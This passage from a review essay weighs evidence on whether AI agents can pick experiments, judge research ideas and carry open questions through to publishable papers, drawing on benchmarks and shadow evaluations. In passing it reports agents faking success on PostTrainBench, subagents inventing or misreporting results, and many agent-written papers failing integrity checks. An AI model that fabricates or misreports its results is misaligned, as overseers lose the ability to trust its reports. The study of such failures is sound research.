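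Three models audited the results. An experiment counted as sound if most auditors found it valid and faithful to its plan, as valuable if their median rating was at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, and as new if neither of two model judges with literature search found close prior work. Of the 415 experiments, 194 met all three conditions. The success rate was about three in five for the four larger models and about one in five for the two smaller ones, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Teams did slightly better than single researchers, but the difference was not statistically significant, and teams cost about $24 per set instead of $15.

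Most of the proposals were sensible next steps. Three models later reviewed the delivered experiments and judged that 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight sets from the larger models began with the same check of a correctness argument in the appendix. Of the 194 sound, valuable and new experiments, 73 also went beyond the paper in a way the reviewers did not think obvious.

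The thresholds show how well the models could define success for their own experiments, which is part of solving an ill-structured problem. The reviewers found the evidence inconclusive in a fifth of the sound experiments that passed their threshold. Sometimes the result depended on where the model had set the threshold. Four sets tested the same claim about one paper's method, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three sets required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but only 38% of them gave informative evidence about their hypothesis, compared with 74% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

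The models' rankings were less impressive than their proposals. A model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the first experiment the model wrote down was the favourite about as often. The top-ranked experiment was ahead by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), so a useful advantage and a small disadvantage are both still possible. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

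Even the advantage over a random pick may overstate the models' judgment. Their first choices passed the threshold in 47% of sets and their last choices in 29%. The auditors, who had seen the results, also tended to rank experiments higher if they had passed. The models and the auditors may therefore have agreed partly because both favoured experiments that were likely to turn out as planned, which are not always the most informative.

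Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a baseline that gave every experiment the pass rate on the other six papers. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans did about as well, so searching the literature and having access to the code did not measurably improve the original model's forecasts. This is possibly because each plan had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, so the fresh copy may already have had most of the information it needed.

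These results are consistent with Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that their best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on a fixed problem. That model saw a score after each experiment and could change course, whereas Kanke's models had to rank the experiments before seeing any results. Kanke had no human researchers rank the experiments, so people might have done no better.

### How well do model judges match experts?

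All of Kanke's quality labels come from models, and two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. As a check, Kanke had another model insert a defect into copies of ten experiments. A majority of the auditors flagged eight copies and none of the originals. The auditors were much less reliable on matters of opinion. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 387 of the 415 experiments distinct from existing work, while GPT-6.1 Sol judged only 298 distinct. A different panel might therefore have reached a total well above or below 194.

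Studies comparing model judges with human experts on written proposals have found widely different levels of agreement. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues found that reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time when sorting the best quarter of ideas from the worst. The best model judge agreed with them 53.3% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In the newer comparison by Chen and colleagues, 14 model judges matched the experts' overall preference between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%.

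In Chen and colleagues' study, the best model matched the experts' judgments on 72.6% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another on only 56.8%. These percentages are probably not comparable, so the gap may not mean that the model is the better judge. A model that predicts the majority view can match individual experts more often than they match each other, because each expert sometimes departs from the majority. But if two experts agree on 56.8% of pairs, leaving ties aside, even a perfect predictor of the majority would match a single expert at most 68% of the time, and the best model's score is above that limit. Chen and colleagues measured expert agreement only on pairs that at least two experts had seen, and gave partial credit for ties. On another measure, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.61, which suggests that they agreed more closely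 than 56.8% implies.

Models did worse in AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers picked the preferred proposal in about 77% of the 92 pairs, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, and the other 18 models all scored within that range. Fable 5's result could also be luck, since one of 19 models might well reach 60% by chance. However, its score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest.

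The human figure of 77% applies only to pairs of proposals on which someone had a clear preference. When the ten researchers first rated the proposals on their own, they agreed 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, and after Baig and colleagues dropped judgments that the researchers weren't strongly confident about. It reached 77% when only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five were kept. In the first round, the researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. One reader of the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

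The two 2026 studies probably got such different results because they paired different kinds of proposals. Chen and colleagues compared proposals from many systems, and the weaker systems often wrote short, generic ones, so a judge could do well by picking the more complete proposal. In TASTE, every proposal came from the same model and scaffold, so a judge had to rely more on the merits of the ideas. If this explanation is right, TASTE's lower figures are better evidence of whether a model could choose among its own ideas.

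Some of the models' errors were systematic. The order of the two proposals influenced their choices, and they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions told them not to. They also made little use of novelty. When Baig and colleagues asked models which proposal was more novel, the answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (between 0.36 and 0.51 for five leading models) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. This fits earlier findings, cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), that model-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and neglect novelty. Models may also be too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,099 machine-learning proposals with soundness scores from conference reviewers, and Kanke describes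 the result as a strong bias towards approval.

Citations are a standard that does not depend on a panel's opinion, but they may not be a better one. *TastyBench* (2025) found that leading models were bad at predicting which papers would gain citations faster, but it also suggested that citations might be a flawed measure of research taste.

Only some disagreement among experts is a clash of values of the kind that Rittel and Webber described. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different factual expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one researcher had misread the proposal. Experiments could settle many of the factual disputes, so much of the difficulty in judging these proposals comes from missing evidence.

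The evidence that models can produce good ideas is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can identify them. In the 2024 study, one of the researchers also chose the agent's best ideas by hand. Only 17 of his 49 choices were among the agent's own top 49, and reviewers gave his selection 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the agent's. But ideas that people select can also do badly. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 safety proposals with a model, chose the two they liked best and entered them in a real selection round without saying where they came from. The two ranked 37th and last among 74 proposals.

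### Starting without a paper

In these studies, someone had already narrowed the problem before the agent began. Kanke supplied a recent paper, Chen and colleagues supplied the reference list of an existing paper, and Si and colleagues supplied seven topics. Even in shadow evaluations, the agent works on a question that researchers chose for an unpublished paper. AI companies also seem to have left choosing research problems to people, at least until recently. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment of four leading laboratories, covering February and March 2026, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

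Few studies seem to have tested problem formulation without such a starting point. The closest is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models a 2025 snapshot of the research literature. It compared the models' more than 90,000 proposals across four research areas with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature and 18% at proposing the same ideas.

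A research community can overlook good ideas or follow fashions, so a low score on this test does not prove that an idea is bad. But experts who reviewed proposals blind gave the lowest marks to those that matched no human paper, which makes it less likely that the models had found valuable ideas everyone else had missed. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Similarly, in the execution study, the AI ideas looked promising on paper, but their effectiveness scores fell by almost two points once researchers tried them.

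Zhong and colleagues concluded that the models were better at finding the directions a community works on than at turning them into concrete approaches. If a lack of definition alone made problems harder for agents, we would expect the opposite, because choosing a direction is the less defined task. But the comparison is not quite even, because the literature already shows which directions are popular, while the models have to work out a specific method. The models could also read the whole snapshot, so the study does not show how well they would do with a concern that nobody has yet turned into a research area.

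## How well do agents carry an open research question to an answer?

After choosing a question and an experiment, a researcher must still decide what evidence would settle the question, notice when an approach has failed, and judge when the answer is good enough to publish. Researchers make these decisions without a scoring program to guide them. The most detailed evidence on how agents handle such decisions comes from two projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran in the summer of 2026.

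In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't have learned the answer in training or find it on the web, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

### Two unpublished papers

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first is about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and control those traits by changing the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The second is about models that use examples with known answers to predict the missing answers in a table of data. These models become less accurate without warning when the new data differ too much from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when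 accuracy has dropped, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

The agents in these papers were given questions that did not hint at promising approaches, though the second question does state what a good alarm must do. The agents had to choose the data, the comparisons and the standard of proof.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 in model credit and a separate GPU budget, and it could use the web and delegate work to subagents, which are further copies of the model. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it using the NeurIPS form. The agent could also consult three outside AI reviewing tools. The agents originally had five days, but Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth after both submitted drafts that their own reviewing subagents still rated a weak reject.

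| Authors' grades | Personality question | Alarm question |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The more precisely stated question received the lower grade, although two papers with different graders can't show a trend.

The two agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in their rented computers, four of which kept crashing because of a missing folder. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their coauthors. Of the eleven who answered a question about error loops, nine expected an agent to get stuck in one, but neither did.

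Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. An agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect, a minor result that also interested the graders.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked success, which some agents on PostTrainBench did. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. Both agents began with attractive claims and gave them up when the evidence went against them.

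### Five ways the projects went wrong

The agents had poor judgment about what publishable research requires. The agent working on the personality question planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. But after about five hours the first method had produced some positive results, and the agent ignored the other two. It picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each. But it had also trained the model on text typical of each trait, so a high count might only show that the model had picked up the vocabulary. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the paper, called the measure "potentially circular".

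The agents were also uncreative when a study design turned out to be weak. Their own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a researcher might have designed a stronger experiment or asked the question differently. According to the reviewer, the personality paper ended up with a 40-line hedged passage arguing with imaginary critics.

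The agents seldom went back and started again. The agent on the alarm question considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no alarm of the intended kind could exist, and spent ten rounds revising a paper on that claim. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded it, objected that a few failed signals do not show that every signal must fail. The agent did offer a simpler alarm, but Nguyen found that it closely followed published methods. The alarm also scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

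Neither agent made good use of its time and money. The two runs spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World's news report *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Both agents could check their remaining budgets at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to spend the money.

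Finally, the agents stopped following instructions as the days passed. Each had one paid credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one agent used it. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit by running onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Only some of these faults support the forecast that agents struggle with ill-structured problems. The first three arose when the agents had to make a judgment without a definite test. But the page limit and the budget were both clearly defined, and the agents could look up the budget. They may have lost track of both because the project was long, regardless of its structure.

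The coauthors also disagree about the cause of the failures. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents could have had better ideas but committed to their first approach too early. The grades do not settle this. Originality was the personality paper's best mark, but Africa noticed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

### A second model and the critics

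To check whether the scaffold was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tool, Codex. If the agent stopped early, a loop restarted it and gave it a fresh review of its draft. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying hypotheses, so it began testing its chosen solution at scale too late and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing.

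This agent also produced a paper with no new contribution and experiments that were too small. The paper had misformatted figures and no appendices. The agent did better in one respect, by finding and using a dataset that had changed in the real world, whereas the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The similar result makes it less likely that one model or one faulty tool explains the failures, but the instructions could still be at fault because they were nearly the same in both scaffolds.

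Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, reports a criticism from Cong Lu, who helped create an earlier research agent called the AI Scientist. Lu thinks the scaffold constrained the agent too little and that a stricter one would easily fix some of the faults. Sayash Kapoor, who helped lead the study, says the team tried to give the agent a fair chance and is still improving the scaffold. A reader of the team's essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology suggested that keeping to a goal, budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough may depend more on the scaffold than on the model.

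The team had already tried to improve the scaffold. After two pilot runs failed in similar ways, they asked Claude Fable 5 to revise it using the logs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to solve the main problems. The pilots had run without extended reasoning and produced worse papers than the final runs, so how the team ran the model did affect quality. OpenClaw also had a bug that forced the agent on the alarm question to restart 14 times and the other agent five times. Each restart lost some of the agent's memory, which could explain some forgotten instructions, but the agent with fewer restarts failed in the same ways.

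### How much can two papers show?

Two rejections are weak evidence about a success rate, because an agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The descriptions of how the agents failed are stronger evidence than the count, because the same faults appeared in the pilots, the final runs and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol.

No person worked on the questions under the same limits, which is a more serious gap given the conditions for a fair test in section one. The original authors took months, and a good researcher with six days might also have produced a paper that NeurIPS would reject. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the original authors helped set the budgets, that each agent had to answer only one question from the paper, and that the graders complained more about which experiments the agents chose than about how many they ran.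 Those are reasons to think more time wouldn't have helped the agents, but they don't show how a person would have done.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had competing answers of their own, which could have biased their reviews. Africa, for example, wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he said he would leave that comment out of a real review. But the agents' own AI reviewer, which had no competing paper, raised many of the same objections. It was more lenient, mostly giving a weak reject to papers that the experts rejected outright.

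The agents had to submit a paper, and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have pushed the agent working on the alarm question towards its negative result. They think a human researcher would still have changed approach earlier, while there was time to try something else.

They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. This could have affected how they chose the questions and read the logs. To limit the effect, they worked with coauthors who hold other views and released reviews, logs and code, except for the agent's paper and detailed logs for the study that was still unpublished. The survey gives a rough idea of the group's expectations. The median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak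 accept, and seven of the twelve coauthors named creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of a failure.

### Newer agents and self-chosen questions

Kirgis and colleagues plan more shadow evaluations with newer models, but they do not seem to have published any yet. The nearest substitute is *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), a benchmark in which nine agents wrote 135 papers following up existing research. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No paper met all the benchmark's conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. The agents' record on honesty was much worse than in the shadow evaluations, although the two studies may define a breach differently.

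An automated system graded the papers against a checklist written in advance. To test the checklist, the researchers sent scientists three AI papers that followed up the scientists' own work, without saying which agent wrote each one. The checklist covered about 97% of the major weaknesses the scientists pointed out and about 89% of their criticisms of quality and impact. So the checklist covers the right faults, but this doesn't show that the pass mark is in the right place. Because every paper failed, the results also give little idea of how close the best ones came to passing.

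*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had agents choose their own questions. Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed each of the five resulting papers twice. Gemini rated all five good enough for a workshop, a smaller meeting that usually accepts less developed work, while Muse's reviews raised doubts about most of them. Neither model clearly recommended any paper for a main conference. Gemini's overall scores averaged 5.4 out of 10, and Muse's averaged 4.1.

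Both reviewers gave their highest marks for correctness and their lowest for clarity and generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. This fits Kanke's finding that the experiments that models ranked first were the most likely to turn out as planned. An agent that chooses its own question can pick a safer one and avoid the dead ends that ruined the shadow papers. But no human expert graded these papers, and model reviewers may be too lenient.

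### Why acceptance by a conference proves little

Some AI-written papers have passed human peer review. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. The reviewers did not know who had written each paper, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The company then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main programme. People had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), a conference also accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, with varying amounts of human input.

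These results look better than the shadow evaluations, even though they come from older systems. One reason is that most conference reviewers know a question less well than someone who has spent months on it and have only a few hours for each paper. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the main arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

Chance also plays a large part. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

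Together, those two figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If each committee accepted 25 of 100 submissions, and each rejected half of the other's choices, they would have 12 or 13 accepted papers in common. Two committees choosing at random would have about six in common, and two in perfect agreement would have 25. The real committees were therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

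Peer review therefore carries some information, but a single acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good. A single rejection would not show that an agent is worse than human researchers either, since most human submissions are also rejected. But the shadow papers fell far below the threshold. Their graders gave them the two lowest overall marks on the scale and explained in detail what was wrong.

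Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper from a mediocre system has a 15% chance of acceptance, ten independent submissions have about an 80% chance of producing at least one success. The reports on AI Scientist-v2 and Carl give the number of papers the companies entered, but not how many others the systems wrote first. An acceptance therefore shows that a system, sometimes with human help, can produce a paper that passes review, but not how often it would succeed with a question that someone else had chosen.

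### What the laboratories report

AI companies have the most experience using agents in real research, but outsiders can't easily check what they report. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's AI research work by level of autonomy. At the fourth level, Claude leads the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of work that Claude leads at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February.

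These statements are compatible, because a model can lead many pieces of work while people still decide which are worth doing. The index suggests rapid change since the spring. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work that models lead does not measure how good the results were.

OpenAI similarly distinguishes between carrying out research and directing it. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company added that people still set its research priorities.

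In November, OpenAI claimed that agents could complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of a trained model. Specifying what such code must do is usually easier than specifying what would answer an open research question. If that was true of these coding tasks, vague goals cannot explain why the agents failed so many of them.

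## What happens when only the structure of the task changes?

Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains on the NanoGPT speedrun, but expert graders rejected both of its papers on open questions. This fits the forecast that agents do worse on ill-structured problems, but the two tests also differed in length, subject and scoring. The model's training data probably also covered training small language models quickly far more than the questions in two unpublished papers. Most pairs of benchmarks differ in all these ways, so a gap between their scores is weak evidence about the effect of structure.

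One way round this is to have researchers rate many existing tasks for messiness, then adjust statistically for length. Another is to change one part of a task and keep most of it the same. Several teams have done this, although something other than structure always changes too.

### Removing information from a task

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software, each with automatic tests that a correct fix must pass. GPT-4o summarized each report so vaguely that, in principle, an agent could not solve the problem from the summary. The agents then worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary plus a simulated user who knew the details and answered questions. The code and tests were the same in all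 three versions.

Claude Haiku 3.5's success rate was about 74% higher when it could ask questions than when it had only the summary, and about 80% of its rate with full reports. This implies that its rate with the summary alone was only about 46% of its full-report rate (0.80/1.74), and that asking questions recovered a little under two-thirds of the successes it lost without the details. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also reached 80% of its full-report rate by asking questions, while two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% and 54%.

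The three versions differed in more than vagueness. Agents with the full report also saw the developers' discussion of the problem, and the simulated user could tell an agent which files to change. The public fixes may also have been in some models' training data, which would make a vague summary less of a disadvantage.

The agents asked questions because the instructions required it, and they almost never asked any when the prompt did not mention questions. In a separate test, models received either the full report or the summary and had to decide whether to ask. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time when the prompt strongly encouraged questions and 74% when it was neutral. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked only about what they could not find there. Part of the missing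 structure was therefore still available in the code, and a better agent could recover more of it.

*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 software tasks with missing information, found that agents' performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions.

In a later experiment with newer models and longer tasks, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks. They counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents use software tools, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 47%, then rose to 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, GPT-5.2 fell from 88% to 69% and recovered fully, to 91%, when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 96% to 79% on the same benchmark and did not improve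 when it could ask questions, which it did in only 11% of attempts.

The sizes of these drops depend heavily on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They started with tasks that agents could already do, which pushed the starting scores towards 100%. They then tested the altered versions on trial agents and filled half of the MCP-Atlas sample with versions those agents always failed. On SWE-Bench Pro, such versions made up only 31 of 100, and the drops were smaller. The gains from asking are better evidence, because they come from comparing the same altered tasks with and without a user to ask.

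### Does it matter which information is missing?

A problem can lack a goal, some of its givens, or rules about which moves the solver may make. If the label "ill-structured" is useful for prediction, it should matter which of these is missing, and a missing goal should probably do the most harm. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 short computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or writing a report from sales data. Each task has a full version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full version asks for an exact count of the lines in a file, the version with an ambiguous goal asks for a "suitable summary", and the version with no goal names the file without saying what to produce.

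Five models, working in four scaffolds, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. An attempt succeeded if the agent finished the original task and obeyed all its constraints, including any that the altered version left out.

| Version of the task | Finished the work | Obeyed the constraints | Success (both) | Estimated success if someone had answered the agent's questions |
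|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An unclear goal, which left agents to work out what to produce, lowered success by about 58 percentage points on average. Unclear context, which left them to work out where the right data were, lowered it by about 53. These similar drops are evidence against the idea that an undefined goal is a special kind of difficulty for agents. The evidence isn't decisive, because it is unknown whether Huang and colleagues removed equal amounts of information in the two cases.

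The last row of the table shows a problem with all these experiments. When the constraints were missing, agents finished the work as often as before, but every one of those attempts failed because the agent broke a rule nobody had told it about. A human contractor would probably fail too. Agents with an unclear goal can fail similarly, by choosing a reasonable interpretation that differs from the grader's. Part of each drop therefore measures how hard the missing information is to guess.

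Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average on the full version. This assumes that an answer would have restored everything that was missing. The estimates stay far below 76.5% mainly because agents seldom asked. They asked in about one run in ten with three of the four scaffolds, and in about one in four with the other.

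According to the estimates, agents that get answers to their questions would do better with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, although without answers they did worse. This may be because, as Pu and colleagues observed, vague wording often led agents to make a confident but wrong assumption, whereas a complete gap was easier to notice and ask about.

The effect of missing information also depended on the system. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the full tasks but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when information was missing, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash ranked first. This fits Simon's view that a problem's structure depends partly on the solver. A forecast based on the task alone would therefore get the order of these models wrong.

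Each run had a five-minute limit, so errors accumulating over days of work cannot explain these results. But an agent that spends longer searching for an unclear source is more likely to run out of time, and Huang and colleagues counted timeouts as failures.

### Scoring the same work twice

Researchers can find out how much the choice between automatic tests and human judges matters by scoring the same agent work both ways. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), early-2025 agents attempted 18 real tasks that had taken the developers of two large open-source projects between 20 minutes and four hours. The agents' code often did what it should but wasn't usable as it stood. Some of it had too few tests of its own, and some was badly formatted or poorly written.

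METR (2026) followed this with a larger study in March. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 fixes that five models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

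METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of the human rate, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below those from automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were for real faults that the tests had missed, where the fix broke other code or did not solve the reported problem.

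The time horizon also depends on how solutions are scored. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pass the tests half the time on problems that take a person about 50 minutes, but would satisfy a maintainer half the time only on problems that take about 8 minutes. METR is more confident in the direction of this difference than in its size, because most problems in the set are short and the estimates rely on extrapolation.

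The agents solved the same problem in both cases and did not know the scoring method, so the gap cannot show that they find open-ended problems harder. But it does show that tasks judged by experts could easily appear twice as hard as tasks scored by automatic tests, even if an agent is equally good at both.

The maintainers' standard was both stricter and less explicit than the tests, and METR's figures don't separate the effects of these two differences. The agents also didn't get the chance that human developers normally have to respond to reviews. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. If so, the agents fell short partly because nobody had written the standard down for them.

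### Single steps and whole projects

The usual evidence that agents struggle with open-ended research is that they can do the parts of a project but not the whole. AstaBench, a collection of more than 2,400 research problems from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has three categories that cover parts of a project: literature search and understanding, writing and running code, and data analysis. In the fourth, end-to-end discovery, an agent takes a research idea through to working code and a written report.

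When Ai2 first published AstaBench results in August 2025, the best agent scored about 53% overall. It completed only 3% of the hardest end-to-end tasks without a fault, although it often got 60–70% of the required steps right (Ai2, *AstaBench update*, 2026). This looks like strong evidence that completing a whole project requires something that completing separate steps does not.

However, compounding errors can produce the same pattern. Suppose a project has ten steps, an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the project. If the steps are independent, the agent will complete 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of its projects, even if every step is a well-posed task with its own test. Raising the success rate on each step to 90% would raise the completion rate to about 35%.

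The close match with Ai2's figure is partly a coincidence, because real projects vary in their number of steps and the steps are not independent. Mistakes often cluster. If an agent gets 95% of steps right in half of its projects and 45% in the other half, its average is still 70%, but it will complete about 30% of the projects. But one early mistake can also ruin every step that depends on it. To test whether whole projects are harder than their parts, researchers would need to give agents each step separately, with correct inputs, and multiply the success rates. Open-endedness would be needed as an explanation only if the completion rate for whole projects were clearly below that product.

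Ai2's April 2026 update tested newer models on the same collection. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 58.0% overall, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at less than half the cost per problem. Since the first results, the best scores had risen substantially in end-to-end discovery and coding, but only moderately in data analysis and literature understanding. If open-endedness were the main obstacle, we might expect end-to-end discovery to have improved least.

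In the end-to-end category, Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 10.2 points, or 17%, which implies scores of roughly 70 and 60. Opus 4.7 therefore did better in the most open-ended category than overall. Each category awards points differently, so this doesn't show that whole projects are easier than literature searches. But a kind of work that looks nearly impossible when only a perfect result counts can look quite manageable when partial success earns credit.

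One result suggests that whole projects require something that other tasks don't. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the other three categories but did worse in end-to-end discovery. The difference may be persistence, because Opus 4.7 took 54% more steps than Opus 4.6 to get its higher score. The scoring could also have favored Opus 4.7, since a Claude model judged the end-to-end work.

OpenAI's FrontierScience, a set of science questions from December 2025, shows a similar contrast. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on Olympiad questions, which have short, definite answers, and 25% on Research questions, which scientists based on the kind of problem they meet in their own work. But the Research questions also take longer, and a model grades the answers out of ten, with seven as a pass. Both sets provide the question, so neither tests whether a model can formulate a problem.

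### Different claims in the same report

Comparing different kinds of statements from the same reports avoids some of these difficulties, because the system and the projects stay the same. Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, analyses data and reads papers for hours, then writes a report. In a November 2025 evaluation, scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports. They found that 85.5% of the statements about data analysis and 82.1% of those about the literature were accurate, but only 57.9% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation.

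Interpretation is the least defined of the three activities, so the result fits the forecast. But interpretations also depend on other claims. If one needs a correct analysis and a correct reading of the literature, and errors in the two are independent, both will be correct only about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). That would account for nearly half of the drop. The sample was also small. Only 11 of 19 interpretive statements were accurate, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. Scientists can check an analysis by rerunning it but must use judgment to assess an interpretation, so they may grade interpretations more strictly or more leniently.

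### Which comparisons reveal most about structure?

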